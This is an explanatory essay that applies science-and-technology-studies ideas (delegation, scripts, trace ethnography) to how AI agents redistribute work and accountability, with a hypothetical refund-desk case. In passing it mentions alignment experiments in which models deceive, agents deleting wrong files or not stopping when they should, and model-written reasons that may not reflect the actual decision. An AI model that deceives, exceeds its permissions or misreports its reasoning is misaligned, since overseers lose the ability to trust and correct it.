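# How Deployed AI Agents Redistribute Agency Within Organizations

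## AI agents in organizations and the question of who acts

An AI agent is a system that runs on an AI model, pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools. It can answer questions as a chatbot does, but it can also search a company's files, change its code, book a meeting or post in a team's chat. Organizations place agents in workflows, the recurring sequences of steps by which people and software turn a request into finished work. A person or a piece of software carries out each step, and a person usually also decides whether the step should happen, checks it, and answers for it if it goes wrong. When an agent takes over one step, any of these jobs can move, even if nobody planned for it.

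*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) reports an employee's account of teammates who no longer reply to calls for help in the group chat. According to the employee, the team's agent reacts to the thread, everyone assumes that someone is handling the matter, and no help comes. Nobody had decided that colleagues should stop helping. This is one person's account, with no message log to support it, but it raises the question of who, after the agent's arrival, does the work in that chat, who decides what needs doing, who checks that it was done, and who is responsible if it was not.

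Many American workplaces now use AI, but only a minority of employees use it daily. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily, according to the polling firm Gallup's figures for the third quarter of 2026. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) puts weekly use at 28%, based on a two-year study by Gallup and two workforce organizations. These figures cover AI in general, so they don't measure how far agents in particular have spread.

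Frequent AI users tell Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration. That is probably accurate for many uses, since drafting an email with a chatbot changes little for coworkers. But users report on their own work, so the survey can miss effects on non-users, such as an employee who never gets a reply. Users also don't represent the workforce evenly. Jones (2026) found in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that they are more likely than other employees to already hold good jobs.

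Alignment means getting AI systems to behave in line with the intentions and interests of the people they should serve. Researchers have often looked for failures of alignment in the model and its design. In an early paper on "language agents", Kenton and colleagues (2021) traced harms such as manipulation to misspecification, a gap between what designers intended and what they implemented. Testing often focuses on the model too. In model-centric evaluation, a tester gives a model questions or tasks and scores its outputs or behaviour, leaving out the organization that will use it. The tester can repeat the procedure, compare models and finish before anyone comes to harm, but cannot see effects within the organization, such as colleagues no longer helping.

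### Two meanings of agency

This way of testing reflects a common view among AI researchers that agency is a property an individual system has to a greater or lesser degree. Many sociologists and anthropologists instead treat agency as something that arises between parties. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle argue that the individual view is incoherent.

They began by searching for well-cited AI publications and following the citations in both directions, and picked out six typical definitions of an agent from the mid-1990s, when software agents became a serious research topic. They compared these with a scheme from the linguistic anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers the capacity to control one's behaviour, compose it towards an end, and anticipate how others will react. Accountability covers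 other people's evaluation of the behaviour (praise, blame, a demand for reasons), as well as entitlements and obligations to act. All six definitions included control and composition. Only one, by the multi-agent systems researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, included anticipation or any element of accountability, in his case obligation. The other five placed agency wholly inside the individual system.

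Timaite and Castelle find the same habit in recent work, such as a 2023 OpenAI white paper that treats "agenticness" as a potentially helpful property of a system. They begin their objection by noting that people disagree about what counts as an agent. In one experiment, some participants came to regard a chatbot as agentic, while others using the same kind of system did not. Timaite and Castelle argue that to treat something as an agent is to hold it answerable, which means thinking that it can owe an explanation or deserve blame. Because answerability is a relation, inspecting a model alone can't reveal it, and it makes no sense to say that a model acquires more of it as its abilities improve. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". They also raise the political concern that a company that persuades the public its product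 is an agent may persuade them to blame the product too.

Timaite and Castelle use the same reasoning to sharply criticize some alignment research. They argue that an experimenter who instructs a model to want an outcome that requires deceit has already treated the model as a party with duties and entitlements. When the experimenter then reports deception, they reply that the experimenter gave the model its agency at the start.

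The individual view is stronger than this suggests. If two models are used in the same product, with the same tools and colleagues, one may plan better or continue more often when it should stop. The surrounding relations are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. Anyone deciding whether to give an agent access to a database needs to know about such differences beforehand. Enfield and Kockelman's scheme allows for them, because control, composition and anticipation can vary between systems, whether or not several people and machines share them. The charge of circularity also has limits. If a researcher gives an agent an ordinary task and it deletes the wrong files, the files are gone regardless of what anyone thinks about the agent's status.

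But the agent could delete the files only because someone had given it permission. Part of what looks like the system's own power is access that an administrator granted and can revoke. A model's abilities are partly its own, its reach depends on what people connect it to, and its accountability, if it ever has any, depends on how people and the law treat it.

Timaite and Castelle predicted that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent", because it still sounded absurd to blame an agent or to expect it to return a gift. By 2026, companies were nonetheless offering agents for teams, including Claude Tag, Grok Bot and Slackbot, which Qadri and colleagues cite as examples. Organizations can evidently give a system consequential work without settling whether it can be held accountable, which is why the division of work and blame is worth studying.

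Science and technology studies (STS) is the social-scientific study of how people make and use science and technology and how both shape social order. It has a thinner concept of agency that suits the purpose. Actor-network theory (ANT), an approach within STS, treats people and things alike as actors whose capacities come from their connections. For Bruno Latour, its best-known proponent, an actor is whatever makes a difference to what happens, so a door closer or a list can qualify. Timaite and Castelle distrust this as well. Citing the sociologist Monica Casper, they warn that attributing agency to things may draw attention away from the people who hold power over them. But making a difference need not entail being responsible for it. Agency in the thin sense is only the capacity to make a difference in a workflow, and it implies neither consciousness nor responsibility. An investigator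 therefore has to ask separately, in each case, who is responsible.

### The same scanner in two hospitals

Organizational researchers studied a case of unplanned redistribution of agency long before AI agents existed. In *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986), Stephen Barley followed two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban, as each introduced the same kind of CT scanner, a machine that builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. Technologists operate the scanner, and radiologists, who are doctors, interpret the images. Barley observed both occupations before the scanners arrived and for nearly nine months after they went into service. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells his findings in detail.

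Suburban hired a radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, and moved two technologists who did not know it into the unit. At first the radiologist stated his preferences, often with reasons, and gave the technologists more discretion as they proved competent. By the end of the third week they were solving problems together. Then five radiologists without CT experience began to rotate through the unit. The technologists discreetly taught them and even offered interpretations of scans, while the radiologists blamed the technologists for equipment faults. To escape the embarrassment, the radiologists withdrew to their office, and the technologists took over the routine decisions about how to scan.

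At Urban, the radiologists had almost all the expertise. The hospital recruited one experienced radiologist, assigned one of its own who kept up with the literature, and transferred eight technologists from other kinds of imaging. The radiologists gave orders without explaining them, contradicted their own instructions and took over the controls. The technologists saw no method in the orders, so they kept asking what to do next. The radiologists took the questions as a refusal to learn and became more controlling. After four weeks, they tried staying away to encourage independence, but the technologists followed them to their office with questions, and two weeks later the radiologists came back. Technologists gained discretion only after Urban had transferred out the four whom the radiologists thought least competent and brought in radiologists new to CT. Unlike their counterparts at Suburban,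 these newcomers readily asked for advice. Even then, radiologists stayed available to guide the scanning, and they kept more of their traditional authority throughout than those at Suburban.

Nobody could have predicted these two outcomes from the scanner's specifications, but the scanner did make a difference. In both hospitals, technologists ended up making more of the operational decisions than they had at the start, and the shift came when they knew the machine better than the doctors on duty. The comparison was not controlled, since Suburban began with two experienced technologists and Urban with none. Barley suggested that the distribution of expertise might explain much of the contrast. Black and colleagues built a simulation model based on this suggestion, in which the scanner's benefits tend to arrive fastest when doctors and technologists have a balance of skill in operating it.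 Two hospitals are a small base for a theory, but Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, calls Barley's the seminal study in a line of research where one technology had very different consequences in highly similar organizations.

Orlikowski (2000) argues in *Using Technology and Constituting Structures* that designers build properties into a technology, but the rules and resources that organize people's work with it exist only as people enact them in repeated use. Her example is Notes, a program for shared databases and email, at a large consulting firm. The firm's technical staff used it to trade problems and solutions, which strengthened their existing habit of cooperation. Consultants mostly ignored it, some because they could not bill clients for the time, and the half-dozen managers and partners she shadowed after their training opened it for about two minutes a day.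 Orlikowski adds that a technology's physical properties and its integration into a larger system limit how people can use it.

AI agents fit this view less well. Notes did nothing for the consultants who didn't open it, but an agent permitted to act on its own initiative can join a conversation uninvited. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) notes that agents also produce plans and critiques, and that one agent's plan can set the tasks for whoever works next. Liu calls groups of agents a "partial organizational analogue" because they divide and coordinate work as human organizations do, but rely on prompts, memory and permissions rather than trust, identity and moral accountability. Liu compared seven ways of organizing agents on 8,000 simulated tasks and also examined runs with real language models. Forms that imitated human organization often did worse when they added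 handoffs that lost information. The evidence is largely synthetic, but it suggests that how agents are organized matters even before a person enters the workflow. People also remain responsible when agents do the work, as in Liu's examples of lawyers who are accountable for advice when agents review the contracts and engineers who are accountable for what they deploy when agents write the code.

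### What a test of the model might miss

The chat agent episode does not by itself prove that model tests miss the kind of harm it caused. The agent's model could have passed a test that scored its reactions to thousands of messages for tone, accuracy and respect for permissions, because the trouble lay in how colleagues interpreted the reaction. But it might have failed a test that checked whether the person in the thread had received any help, and a more elaborate test could have included simulated colleagues. Qadri and colleagues recommend evaluating agents inside real workflows, but they did not run a model test alongside their interviews to see what it would have detected.

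If the methods of STS have something to add to alignment research, tracing how tasks, decisions, checks and blame shift should reveal conflicts between what a deployed arrangement does and the purposes it should serve, including some that a competent test of the model would have missed. If such a test would have caught all of them, tracing describes failures more richly but doesn't provide a new way to detect them. Documented deployments can help settle the question, provided that someone recorded who did the work, made decisions, checked the work and was held responsible, both before and after the agent was introduced.

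## How artifacts carry tasks and constraints

Long before companies had AI agents, sociologists were working out how to describe what an object contributes to an organization, starting with objects far simpler than software. The most famous example is a door that Latour (1992) describes in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, at a building in Paris where a group of historians of science worked. One freezing day in February, someone hung a handwritten note on it that read "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed". *Groom* is French for an automatic door-closer. The note was a joke about the broken closer, but it also gave the closer's job to everyone who read it.

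### What a door-closer does

Latour explains delegation with the example of a door. Walls keep out cold and noise, but people need to get through them. Without a door, anyone who wanted to enter would have to knock a hole in the wall, and someone would have to rebuild it afterwards. With a hinged door, a gentle push is enough. Latour advises the reader to list the work required in each case in two columns and compare them. The difference is the work the hinge does. In his terms, the carpenter has delegated to the hinge the work of opening and resealing the wall. More generally, delegation means transferring a task or constraint from one person or artifact to another person or artifact.

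He uses the two columns to work out what any artifact does, by imagining what people, or other things, would have to do without it. This test is quick and needs no theory, but its result depends on the alternative one imagines. Without a hinged door, people would hang a curtain over the hole rather than demolish and rebuild the wall twenty times a day, and a hinge saves much less work compared with a curtain than compared with rebuilding. The test is more trustworthy where people have tried the alternatives, as they have with door-closers.

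A hinge does not make people shut the door behind them. A building's managers could try to train every visitor, or they could hire a porter. With a porter, they need to discipline only one person instead of hundreds. But he costs money, he can't watch the door if he has other duties, and he may still fail after two months of perfect reliability. A spring that closes the door takes effort to install but afterwards needs only maintenance, so the managers may prefer it even if a porter would do the job better.

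However, a spring strong enough to shut the door reliably also slams it, so people have to go through quickly and keep their distance from whoever is ahead. Regular users learn to do this, but visitors who don't know the door get bloody noses. The behavior an artifact requires of its users is called prescription, and Latour notes that the cruder the closer, the more skill its users need. A weak spring injures nobody but leaves the door half open. A hydraulic piston works better because it stores energy from the person opening the door and releases it slowly.

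The piston's prescription is milder, but everyone who passes must now push hard enough to load the mechanism. Latour's grandmother and small nephews could not get in unaided. The closer also hindered furniture removers and people carrying packages, who Latour points out are usually working-class or lower-middle-class employees. Nobody need have intended these effects. An engineer who counted how often the door ended up shut would rate the piston highly without noticing that some people could not get through.

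Some people resist a door closer by blocking its arm or wedging the door with a foot, while students at a French management school went on strike for five days to get one for their cafeteria. In the historians' building, the piston still worked but the spring had failed, so passers-by had to shut the door themselves. They had only the note to remind them, and the door was open when Latour crossed the hallway that day.

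### Scripts, and users who depart from them

Latour took the word "prescription" from the sociologist Madeleine Akrich, whose chapter on technical objects appeared alongside his in Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992). In Akrich's account, designers have to guess the skills, tastes and motives of the people who will use an object, and they build these guesses into it. She calls the result a script because, like a film script, it defines roles and a setting. One of her examples is an Angolan hoe with two handles, made for women who carry children on their backs.

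A script doesn't reliably predict how a device will be used, because users may invent other roles for themselves or nobody may take up the intended ones. Akrich therefore doesn't infer a script from the object alone. In her method, de-scription, she goes back and forth between the user the designers imagined and the actual users, and infers the script from the mismatches. These are hard to find with a familiar device because its users adapted to it long ago, so she studied equipment transferred from industrial countries to poorer ones.

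One such object was a solar lighting kit made up of a panel, a battery and a lamp. A French government agency wanted to promote new energy sources and help the French solar-cell industry find a market. The kit looked simple in Paris, but Akrich found that installers in Africa struggled to fit it to rooms of different sizes because the wires had a fixed length and nonstandard plugs. Markets outside the capital did not stock the right fluorescent tubes or the watertight batteries. The only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach. The contractor forbade users to call a local electrician and said he would come twice a year to make repairs.

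The designers chose direct current, which local electricians were not used to, because a transformer would have consumed power. They avoided longer wires because these would have reduced performance. They used nonstandard plugs and sealed batteries, and left out a wall switch, to keep people from tampering with the system. They wanted a kit that would work under all circumstances because they had to satisfy the agency that donated it and the government that received it, neither of which would use it. In their script, the user was docile, and local electricians and shopkeepers had no role.

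Akrich admits that she had not realized the plugs were significant before she left Paris. This is a good argument for fieldwork, but it also suggests that the method is biased toward finding the parts of a script that give users trouble and missing the parts they follow easily.

In French Polynesia, users and an electrician rewrote part of the script of solar kits. The kits had a regulator that cut the current when the battery ran low, because the designers did not trust users to ration themselves. But the regulator could measure the charge only roughly, and its cuts seemed arbitrary to users, who telephoned the electrician when their television went dark. Tired of evening repairs, he installed a fused circuit alongside the regulator so that users could bypass it until he came the next morning. The circuit gave users back the decision whether to keep drawing power from a low battery, which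 the designers had delegated to the regulator. Inspecting the kit as it left the factory would not have revealed this change.

Two artifacts with the same function can also organize people differently. In rural Senegal, an administration bought small generators for village youth groups, which lent or rented them out. The administration paid for the generator and whoever used it for an evening paid for the fuel, so the fuel tank separated the cost of owning the machine from the cost of using it. A solar panel does not separate these costs, since its output depends on climate and latitude and an evening's use costs nothing extra. Akrich argues that replacing the generators with panels would have changed the youth group's relations with the rest of the village, even if the lights had been equally bright.

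Artifacts also affect who gets the blame. When the lighting kits failed, the manufacturers said that people had misused them, and the users' representatives said that the kits were badly designed. Neither accusation prevailed. The Ivory Coast's electricity company, by contrast, had meters. In Abobo, a suburb of Abidjan with 66,854 subscribers, the ratio of energy billed to energy supplied fell from 0.93 to 0.87 in a year, which the company could treat as evidence of illicit connections, corrupt employees or trafficking in meters. One defective type of meter could be stopped with a tap, and the company told its agents to replace those without penalizing the owners. Still, a customer accused of theft had to dispute a whole system of records, while an unhappy owner of a lighting kit had to dispute only the manufacturer's account.

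### The hotel key

Designers often expect resistance and build against it. Latour calls the behaviour an arrangement is meant to produce its programme of action, and behaviour that works against it an anti-programme. His car's programme was "if the car is moving, the driver wears a seat belt", and an alarm sounded until he complied. He had his mechanics disconnect the sensor. Engineers then invented a belt that fastens itself when the driver closes the door. Latour compares looking at the mechanism alone to watching half the court during a tennis match, because it leaves out the resistance the mechanism was built to counter.

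His example of a hotel key follows such a contest through several moves. The manager wants guests to leave their keys at the desk when they go out, and the anti-programme is to walk off with the key. As Ribes, Jackson and colleagues (2013) summarize it in *Artifacts that organize*, the manager can remind, cajole and threaten the guests, or attach a weight that makes the key hard to forget and unpleasant to carry. The table shows a version in which the manager adds one measure after another. Its numbers are invented and illustrate only the direction of change.

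| Measure added | Keys returned by 100 guests (illustrative) | Who complies | What remains of the anti-programme | What the instruction has become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken request | 30 | Guests who listen, remember and want to oblige | Forgetting, misunderstanding, not caring | "Please do this for me" |
| Sign by the exit | 50 | Also guests who forgot but notice the sign | Not reading it, not caring | "This is the rule here" |
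| Heavy weight on the key | 95 | Also guests who care nothing for the rule | Carrying the key in a large bag, removing the weight | "Get rid of this lump" |

Some guests return their keys as a favour to the manager, who asked them to, while others just want the weight out of their pockets. The manager wanted courtesy but settled for self-interest, and counting the keys at the desk can't distinguish the two. If the hotel switched to light plastic cards, many guests would walk off with them, because the weight never gave them a habit of returning keys.

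Latour argues that nobody can bring more people into a programme without adding elements to the arrangement, and that each addition changes the programme slightly. His detailed example is a key from Berlin, where tenants kept forgetting to lock their building's front door behind them. Blacksmiths made a symmetrical key that a tenant cannot withdraw after unlocking the door. The tenant has to push the key through the lock to the other side and turn it again to relock the door before it will come out. The instruction "relock the door behind you" can therefore be shortened to "unlock the door", because anyone who wants the key back must relock it. Even this key has an anti-programme, since a tenant can turn the lock while the door is open, which prevents the door from closing.

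A weight or a lock also lasts longer than a request, which someone has to keep repeating. Latour (1991), in *Technology is Society Made Durable*, argues that artifacts make social forces durable, and that theories of power fall short because they leave artifacts out. His earlier article with the primatologist Shirley Strum made the point with baboons. People can leave some of the work of maintaining a hierarchy to objects, but baboons, as Ribes and colleagues retell it, have a hierarchy only as long as they keep re-establishing it through posturing and aggression.

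But organizations do not always replace words with hardware. Latour observes that Parisian drivers, who ignore painted lines and park on the pavement, usually obey a red light even when no police officer is present. Experienced drivers hardly glance at the manual of an unfamiliar car because they have absorbed its instructions as bodily skill. He also notes that robotics specialists gave up on total automation after learning that some skills are better left to people. An analyst who expects every task to end up in a machine will miss tasks that move back to people.

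### Delegation on the Open Science Grid

Management writers usually use "delegation" to mean that a superior passes authority down to a subordinate. Ribes and colleagues use the word in Latour's sense and apply it to a whole organization, defining it as the in-principle interchangeability of technical and social means to an organizational end. For example, a town can slow traffic with a police officer or a speed bump. Traffic slows either way, but almost everything behind that result changes, and their paper aims to specify those changes.

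The Open Science Grid pools computers at dozens of universities and national laboratories so that scientists can run calculations on one another's machines. Its developers wanted to reduce the need for scientists to talk to each other. Before such grids, a researcher who needed computing power had to find someone who had it, persuade them to share it and agree on terms. Once a team has joined the Grid, its software handles permission automatically.

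In 2007 Ana Damjanovic and her colleagues at the National Institutes of Health and Johns Hopkins University wanted to simulate how proteins behave in water. Their program could run only one simulation at a time on a local machine, and they needed far more computing power. To join the Grid, they adapted the program to its software and negotiated access site by site. After that, they used a digital certificate as their credential. They submitted their simulations, and the Grid divided the work among computers whose owners they never had to meet. A month later they had their statistics, with "no pain, and no babysitting", according to a grid-computing newsletter.

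The other case is a breakdown involving NanoHUB, a project that supports nanotechnology researchers and had already joined the Grid. In November 2008 some of its jobs went to a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and failed because the centre's software did not recognize them as coming from authorized users. The Grid's diagnostic system listed the centre as fully compatible with NanoHUB. An automated message alerted "Alex", the engineer who kept NanoHUB running for its 1,100 scientists. Alex decided the fault was in Wisconsin and wrote to the Grid's support centre at Indiana University, which opened a ticket and sent it to the Wisconsin administrator.

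Nobody there replied. Three hours later a support worker referred the ticket to the Wisconsin centre's national project, and more than a month passed without an answer. For months, work on the ticket stopped and started. Eventually a support worker brought in an outside software specialist, and the support centre closed the ticket on May 22, 2009, six months after the failure. NanoHUB's scientists had not complained, because the Grid was running their jobs elsewhere.

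Ribes and colleagues draw four effects of delegation from these cases. One is that the organization of work changes, because new people and machines come into it. A speed bump replaces the officer's shift with the labour of engineers, planners and road crews, most of it done in advance. The Grid replaced the scientists' negotiations with work by programmers before the first job ran and by technicians whenever something broke. Ribes and colleagues did not measure the hours worked before and after delegation, so their cases show that work moved and changed in kind, but they do not show that the total fell.

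Delegation also changes how people achieve the outcome. Drivers slow down for an officer to avoid a ticket, and for a speed bump to avoid damaging the car. The officer can wave an ambulance through, which the bump cannot do. On the Grid, a certificate check replaced a person's judgment about whether to trust a colleague. The check is faster and treats strangers more evenly, which was partly the aim, because the Grid's developers hoped to open computing resources to people outside a privileged circle of specialists. But it could reject a legitimate user without anyone deciding to, as it did in Wisconsin.

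Responsibility for everyday decisions shifts as well. On the Grid, software engineers and system administrators shared decisions that would seem to belong to managers or senior scientists, such as who may use whose computers and whose jobs run first. The engineers worked with those managers and scientists to write many of these decisions into code, and the administrators adjusted them afterwards. The specialist who investigated NanoHUB's problem noted that the Wisconsin centre strongly favoured jobs from a particle physics experiment. The ticket recorded whose turn it was to act but could not make that person act, which shows how incomplete such a shift can be.

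Finally, some people and their work become harder to see, while others become easier to see. NanoHUB's scientists did not see Alex's exchanges with the support centre, and Alex never communicated directly with the administrator in Wisconsin. This mostly benefited the scientists, who could get on with nanotechnology. But it also gave the people the Grid existed for no reason to press for a repair, which probably helps explain why the fault lasted half a year even though everyone in the ticket acknowledged it. Ribes and colleagues could reconstruct the episode because the ticketing system kept a record, which a corridor conversation would not have left.

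### The dispute over symmetry

ANT's proponents use the term "symmetry" for treating people and things alike. Sociologists of science argued over it in the early 1990s. Pickering's *The Mangle of Practice* describes three sides: ANT; the sociology of scientific knowledge, which explains scientists' beliefs by social causes; and a reflexive school that questioned sociology in the same way.

In *Epistemological chicken*, Collins and Yearley (1992) defended the sociology of scientific knowledge and criticized two studies: Latour's of the door-closer, and one by his colleague Michel Callon that treated scallops as parties to a negotiation with fishermen and marine biologists. They argued that sociologists are experts on what people mean, which rules people take themselves to be following, and how people come to agree that something is a fact. Sociologists have no such access to scallops or door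 springs. To say what a scallop does, they must either repeat what biologists say, and so give up the independence that made the sociology of science worth having, or make something up. Collins and Yearley concluded that symmetry implicitly admits the idea that nature and machines determine what people do.

They also objected that the absence test lets an analyst credit the door with doing almost anything, because the analyst can choose any imaginary substitute for it. Latour concedes in a note that the test has dangers and says that he uses it only for an outline. In practice, he adds, analysts can observe scripts directly in manuals, training sessions, design projects and the talk of people trying out an unfamiliar device.

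In *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, Callon and Latour (1992) replied that critics such as Collins, who worked at the University of Bath, recognized only natural and social explanations and therefore mistook any attention to things for a return to nature. They argued that scientists and engineers draw the line between the natural and the social as they work, so an analyst who assumes it at the outset can't study how they draw it. Symmetry was a rule for description and did not mean that scallops have intentions. Latour's door-closer chapter similarly traces how abilities are distributed between humans and things in each case, without permanently assigning any of them to either.

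The hotel key example supports Collins and Yearley's view. A guest may return the key out of courtesy or just to get rid of the weight, and a description that treats the request and the weight as interchangeable ways of recovering keys leaves out this difference in what the guest means. A weight also cannot be courteous, as a guest can. However, Akrich's lighting kit is hard to explain from meanings alone. The designers did not want to shut out local electricians, and the users could not have said in advance that a plug would do so. Akrich discovered this effect by tracing the plug's role in practice.

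Ribes and colleagues call delegation an analytic framework rather than a theory, and investigators can use it even if they think that only people truly act. Using it involves listing people and artifacts together when asking what affects the result, looking for workarounds, and finding the people whom the arrangement excludes. Akrich's notion of a script is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote the model's responses in advance, but people do write the instructions and set the permissions around it.

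The absence test also applies here, with the same weakness. For the unanswered call for help that Qadri and colleagues report, the test is to consider what would have happened without the agent's reaction. If a colleague would have stepped in, the agent displaced that help. If no one would have replied anyway, the agent displaced nothing and the team already had a problem. The employee's account suggests displacement, but confirming it would require checking the team's older threads.

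## How to trace a change in who does what

The absence test depends on an imagined alternative. An investigator has less to imagine when an organization has just deployed an agent, because people were doing the same work another way a few months earlier. Ribes and colleagues, who drew their four effects of delegation from the Open Science Grid, describe their work as tracing agency as it passes between scientists, technicians, computers and a ticketing system. An investigator can trace how agency passes between people and an AI agent in the same way.

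The investigator chooses a function and lists the people and things that perform it before and after the deployment. The investigator then follows individual cases through the workflow, looking especially for breakdowns and workarounds, and asks who can change the rules, who sees errors and who is accountable for them under each arrangement.

### A refund desk before and after an agent

In a hypothetical example, an online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a week. A clerk used to settle 900 of them and pass the 100 largest to a supervisor. The shop then deployed an agent that reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and pays or refuses the refund. The agent now settles 850 requests and sends the clerk the 50 with unclear order records. The 100 largest still go to the supervisor, who signs them with the agent's recommendation attached.

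The wording of the function affects what counts as a failure. If the function is "clearing the queue", there is little to find except that the agent does it faster. If it is "paying customers what the shop owes them", a fast but wrong refusal is a failure. A purpose that the shop has already stated, for instance in its terms of sale, is safer because managers cannot then dismiss the findings as based on an outsider's standard.

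The list of bearers should include things as well as people. Before the deployment, it contains the clerk, the supervisor, the manager who wrote the refund policy, the policy itself and the payment software. Afterwards, it also contains the agent, its written instructions, the analyst who wrote them and the company that supplies the model.

| | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests settled without the supervisor | Clerk: 900 | Agent: 850; clerk: 50 |
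| Requests the supervisor signs | 100, after reading the file | 100, with the agent's recommendation attached |
| Who words the rule | The manager writes a policy, and the clerk interprets it in each case | The analyst turns the policy into instructions for the agent |
| Who can change the rule | The manager and, in practice, the clerk | The manager, the analyst, and the model's supplier through updates |
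| Who sees a wrong refusal | The clerk has at least read the request | For the agent's 850, nobody, unless the customer complains |
| Who answers to the customer | The clerk, for her own decisions | The clerk, mostly for decisions she did not make |

The person who writes the agent's instructions now shapes 850 outcomes a week and influences another 100 through the recommendations. Most of these requests would end the same way under any sensible wording. But if the policy excludes "used" goods and the analyst writes "opened" instead, the agent will refuse refunds to customers who only opened the box. If 40 of the 850 customers did that, all 40 are refused, and so are the next week's 40. The clerk might also have read the policy too strictly, but she decided one case at a time, and an angry caller could have changed her mind within days.

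Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 2% of the requests it settles. That is 17 wrong refusals a week, or 884 a year, that no employee saw. A clerk with the same error rate would have wrongly refused 18 of her 900 requests, so customers as a group are no worse off than before, and comparing the agent's accuracy with the clerk's would show no difference. But the clerk had read all 18 requests. Although she evidently did not recognize her mistakes when she made them, she could recall the case if a customer called, and after a few similar calls she might have noticed a pattern.

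The shop could give her some of that knowledge back by having her check a sample of the agent's decisions. If she reads 50 of the 850 decisions it makes each week, chosen at random, she will find one wrong refusal on average, and none in roughly one week out of three. If the agent refuses 170 requests a week and she draws her 50 only from those, she will find five wrong refusals on average. But she would miss wrong payments, which cost the shop money and which customers are unlikely to report.

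The supervisor's row is the easiest to misread because her case count doesn't change. She handles 100 requests in both columns, but she used to form her own view from the file and now starts with a recommendation. To find out whether she still makes the decision herself, the investigator would need to know what she reads before she signs and how often she departs from the recommendation.

Counts also leave out what people do to get around the agent. The investigator could find some of these workarounds by following perhaps 20 ordinary requests and 20 odd ones from the customer's first message to the payment. The clerk might, for example, tell callers to write "order number missing" when they reapply, because she knows the agent will then send the request to her. In Latour's terms this is an anti-programme, and it shows that the clerk no longer has an official way to correct a refusal. It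 also means some of her 50 unclear cases are clear ones she has brought back.

Breakdowns are useful because they reveal people whom nobody thought to list. But what one person sees as a breakdown may be routine to another. Ribes and colleagues note that the failed computing job they followed for six months was just another task in the queue for the support technicians. An investigator who asks the technicians about failures may therefore hear of none, and should also ask the refund customers.

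Another step is to check whether the shop could go back to working without the agent. Ribes and colleagues observe that delegation is reversible in principle, but later choices build on it until reversing it becomes difficult or impossible. If the shop has cut the clerk's hours and the new hires have never settled a request themselves, the manager still has the authority to switch the agent off but cannot do so in practice. The power to change the rule has then shifted more than the organization chart shows.

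### Watching people and reading their traces

The oldest way to collect this evidence is to sit with people while they work. An observer at the refund desk can note whom the clerk turns to when she is unsure, which screens she ignores and what she says after closing a case, most of which would otherwise go unrecorded. It helps to arrive early, as Barley did with the CT scanners, so that the observer doesn't have to rely on people's memories of how things used to be. Researchers who cannot wait for a company to deploy a system sometimes bring in a simple working one, called a technology probe, and watch what people do with it.

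Observation is useful for studying agents even though they work inside software. Artz (2026), in *From Digital Turn to Agentic Turn*, draws on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman to argue that agents that appear independent still depend on people's coordination, interpretation and repair, which are often hidden. For example, someone may rephrase a request that the agent misread, or apologize to a customer. The people who do this work usually do not think of it as part of the agent's operation, and a manager would not find it in the agent's performance figures.

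An observer can be in only one place at a time, and many workplaces are now spread across several. *Trace Ethnography* (Geiger and Ribes, 2011) describes a method for such settings that combines participant observation with the records people and software leave behind, such as transaction logs, version histories and messages. The researcher first takes part in the work to learn its routines, then finds out which records each routine leaves, and then uses those records to reconstruct events that nobody watched.

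Geiger and Ribes developed the method on Wikipedia. Their study, *The Work of Sustaining Order in Wikipedia* (Geiger, 2009), examines how volunteers ban vandals, people who deliberately damage articles. The volunteers use programs that line up recent edits for review and put suspicious ones first, such as those that contain obscenities or remove a lot of text. A volunteer can undo an edit and leave a warning on the vandal's page with one click, and the program sets the warning's severity. In the case they reconstructed, several volunteers found, warned and banned a vandal within about 15 minutes without discussing it with one another.

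None of these volunteers had to remember what the vandal had done earlier, because the warnings had accumulated on the vandal's page and the program counted them. An interview with any one volunteer would have revealed only part of what happened. But the records could not show why Wikipedia uses four escalating warnings or what volunteers thought of the routine.

Reading such records takes training. Geiger (2016), in *Trace Ethnography*, recalls that as a student he could read a Wikipedia article's history and understand what people had been doing, while his adviser, Ribes, could not. For example, a short code at the top of an article nominates it for "speedy deletion". An administrator who agrees can delete it without discussion. Anyone except the article's creator may remove the code, which forces the nominator to use a slower procedure. If the creator removes it, others will put it back.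 Geiger knew these rules because other volunteers had told him and someone had once nominated an article of his own.

Geiger therefore counts reading logs as taking part in a community's life only if its members also spend their time reading them. If software generates a log automatically and nobody relies on it, he thinks "ethnography" is probably the wrong word for studying it.

The condition matters for agents because they produce many records that nobody reads. The refund agent might log every order it looks up, while the clerk and supervisor never open the log. They do read the recommendation attached to a large request and the note explaining why a case came to the clerk, so people and agent coordinate through these records. An investigator will need the unread log to find the 17 wrong refusals. It is good evidence of what the software did, but not of what anyone in the shop knew. An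 agent's written reason for a refusal also needs care, because the model generates it and it may not match what led to the decision.

Assembling records can harm the people in them. Each entry may be harmless or even public, but a manager could learn a clerk's mistakes and habits from a month of her entries put together, and she may never have agreed to take part. The problem is practical as well as ethical, because a clerk who expects this will stop leaving honest notes.

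### Mapping substitutions

Long case histories are hard to compare. In *A Note on Socio-Technical Graphs*, Latour, Mauguin and Teil (1992) proposed drawing them as graphs with two dimensions. Association runs across the page and shows which people and things act together in one version of an arrangement. Substitution runs down the page and shows what replaces what in the next version. They also calculated indicators from the graphs and explained how a data bank could hold them.

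The hotel key is the simplest example. *Visualizing the Composition* (Zhu, 2022) reproduces a diagram in which each of the manager's measures forms a new version, and a "front line" between the programme and the anti-programme shifts from one version to the next.

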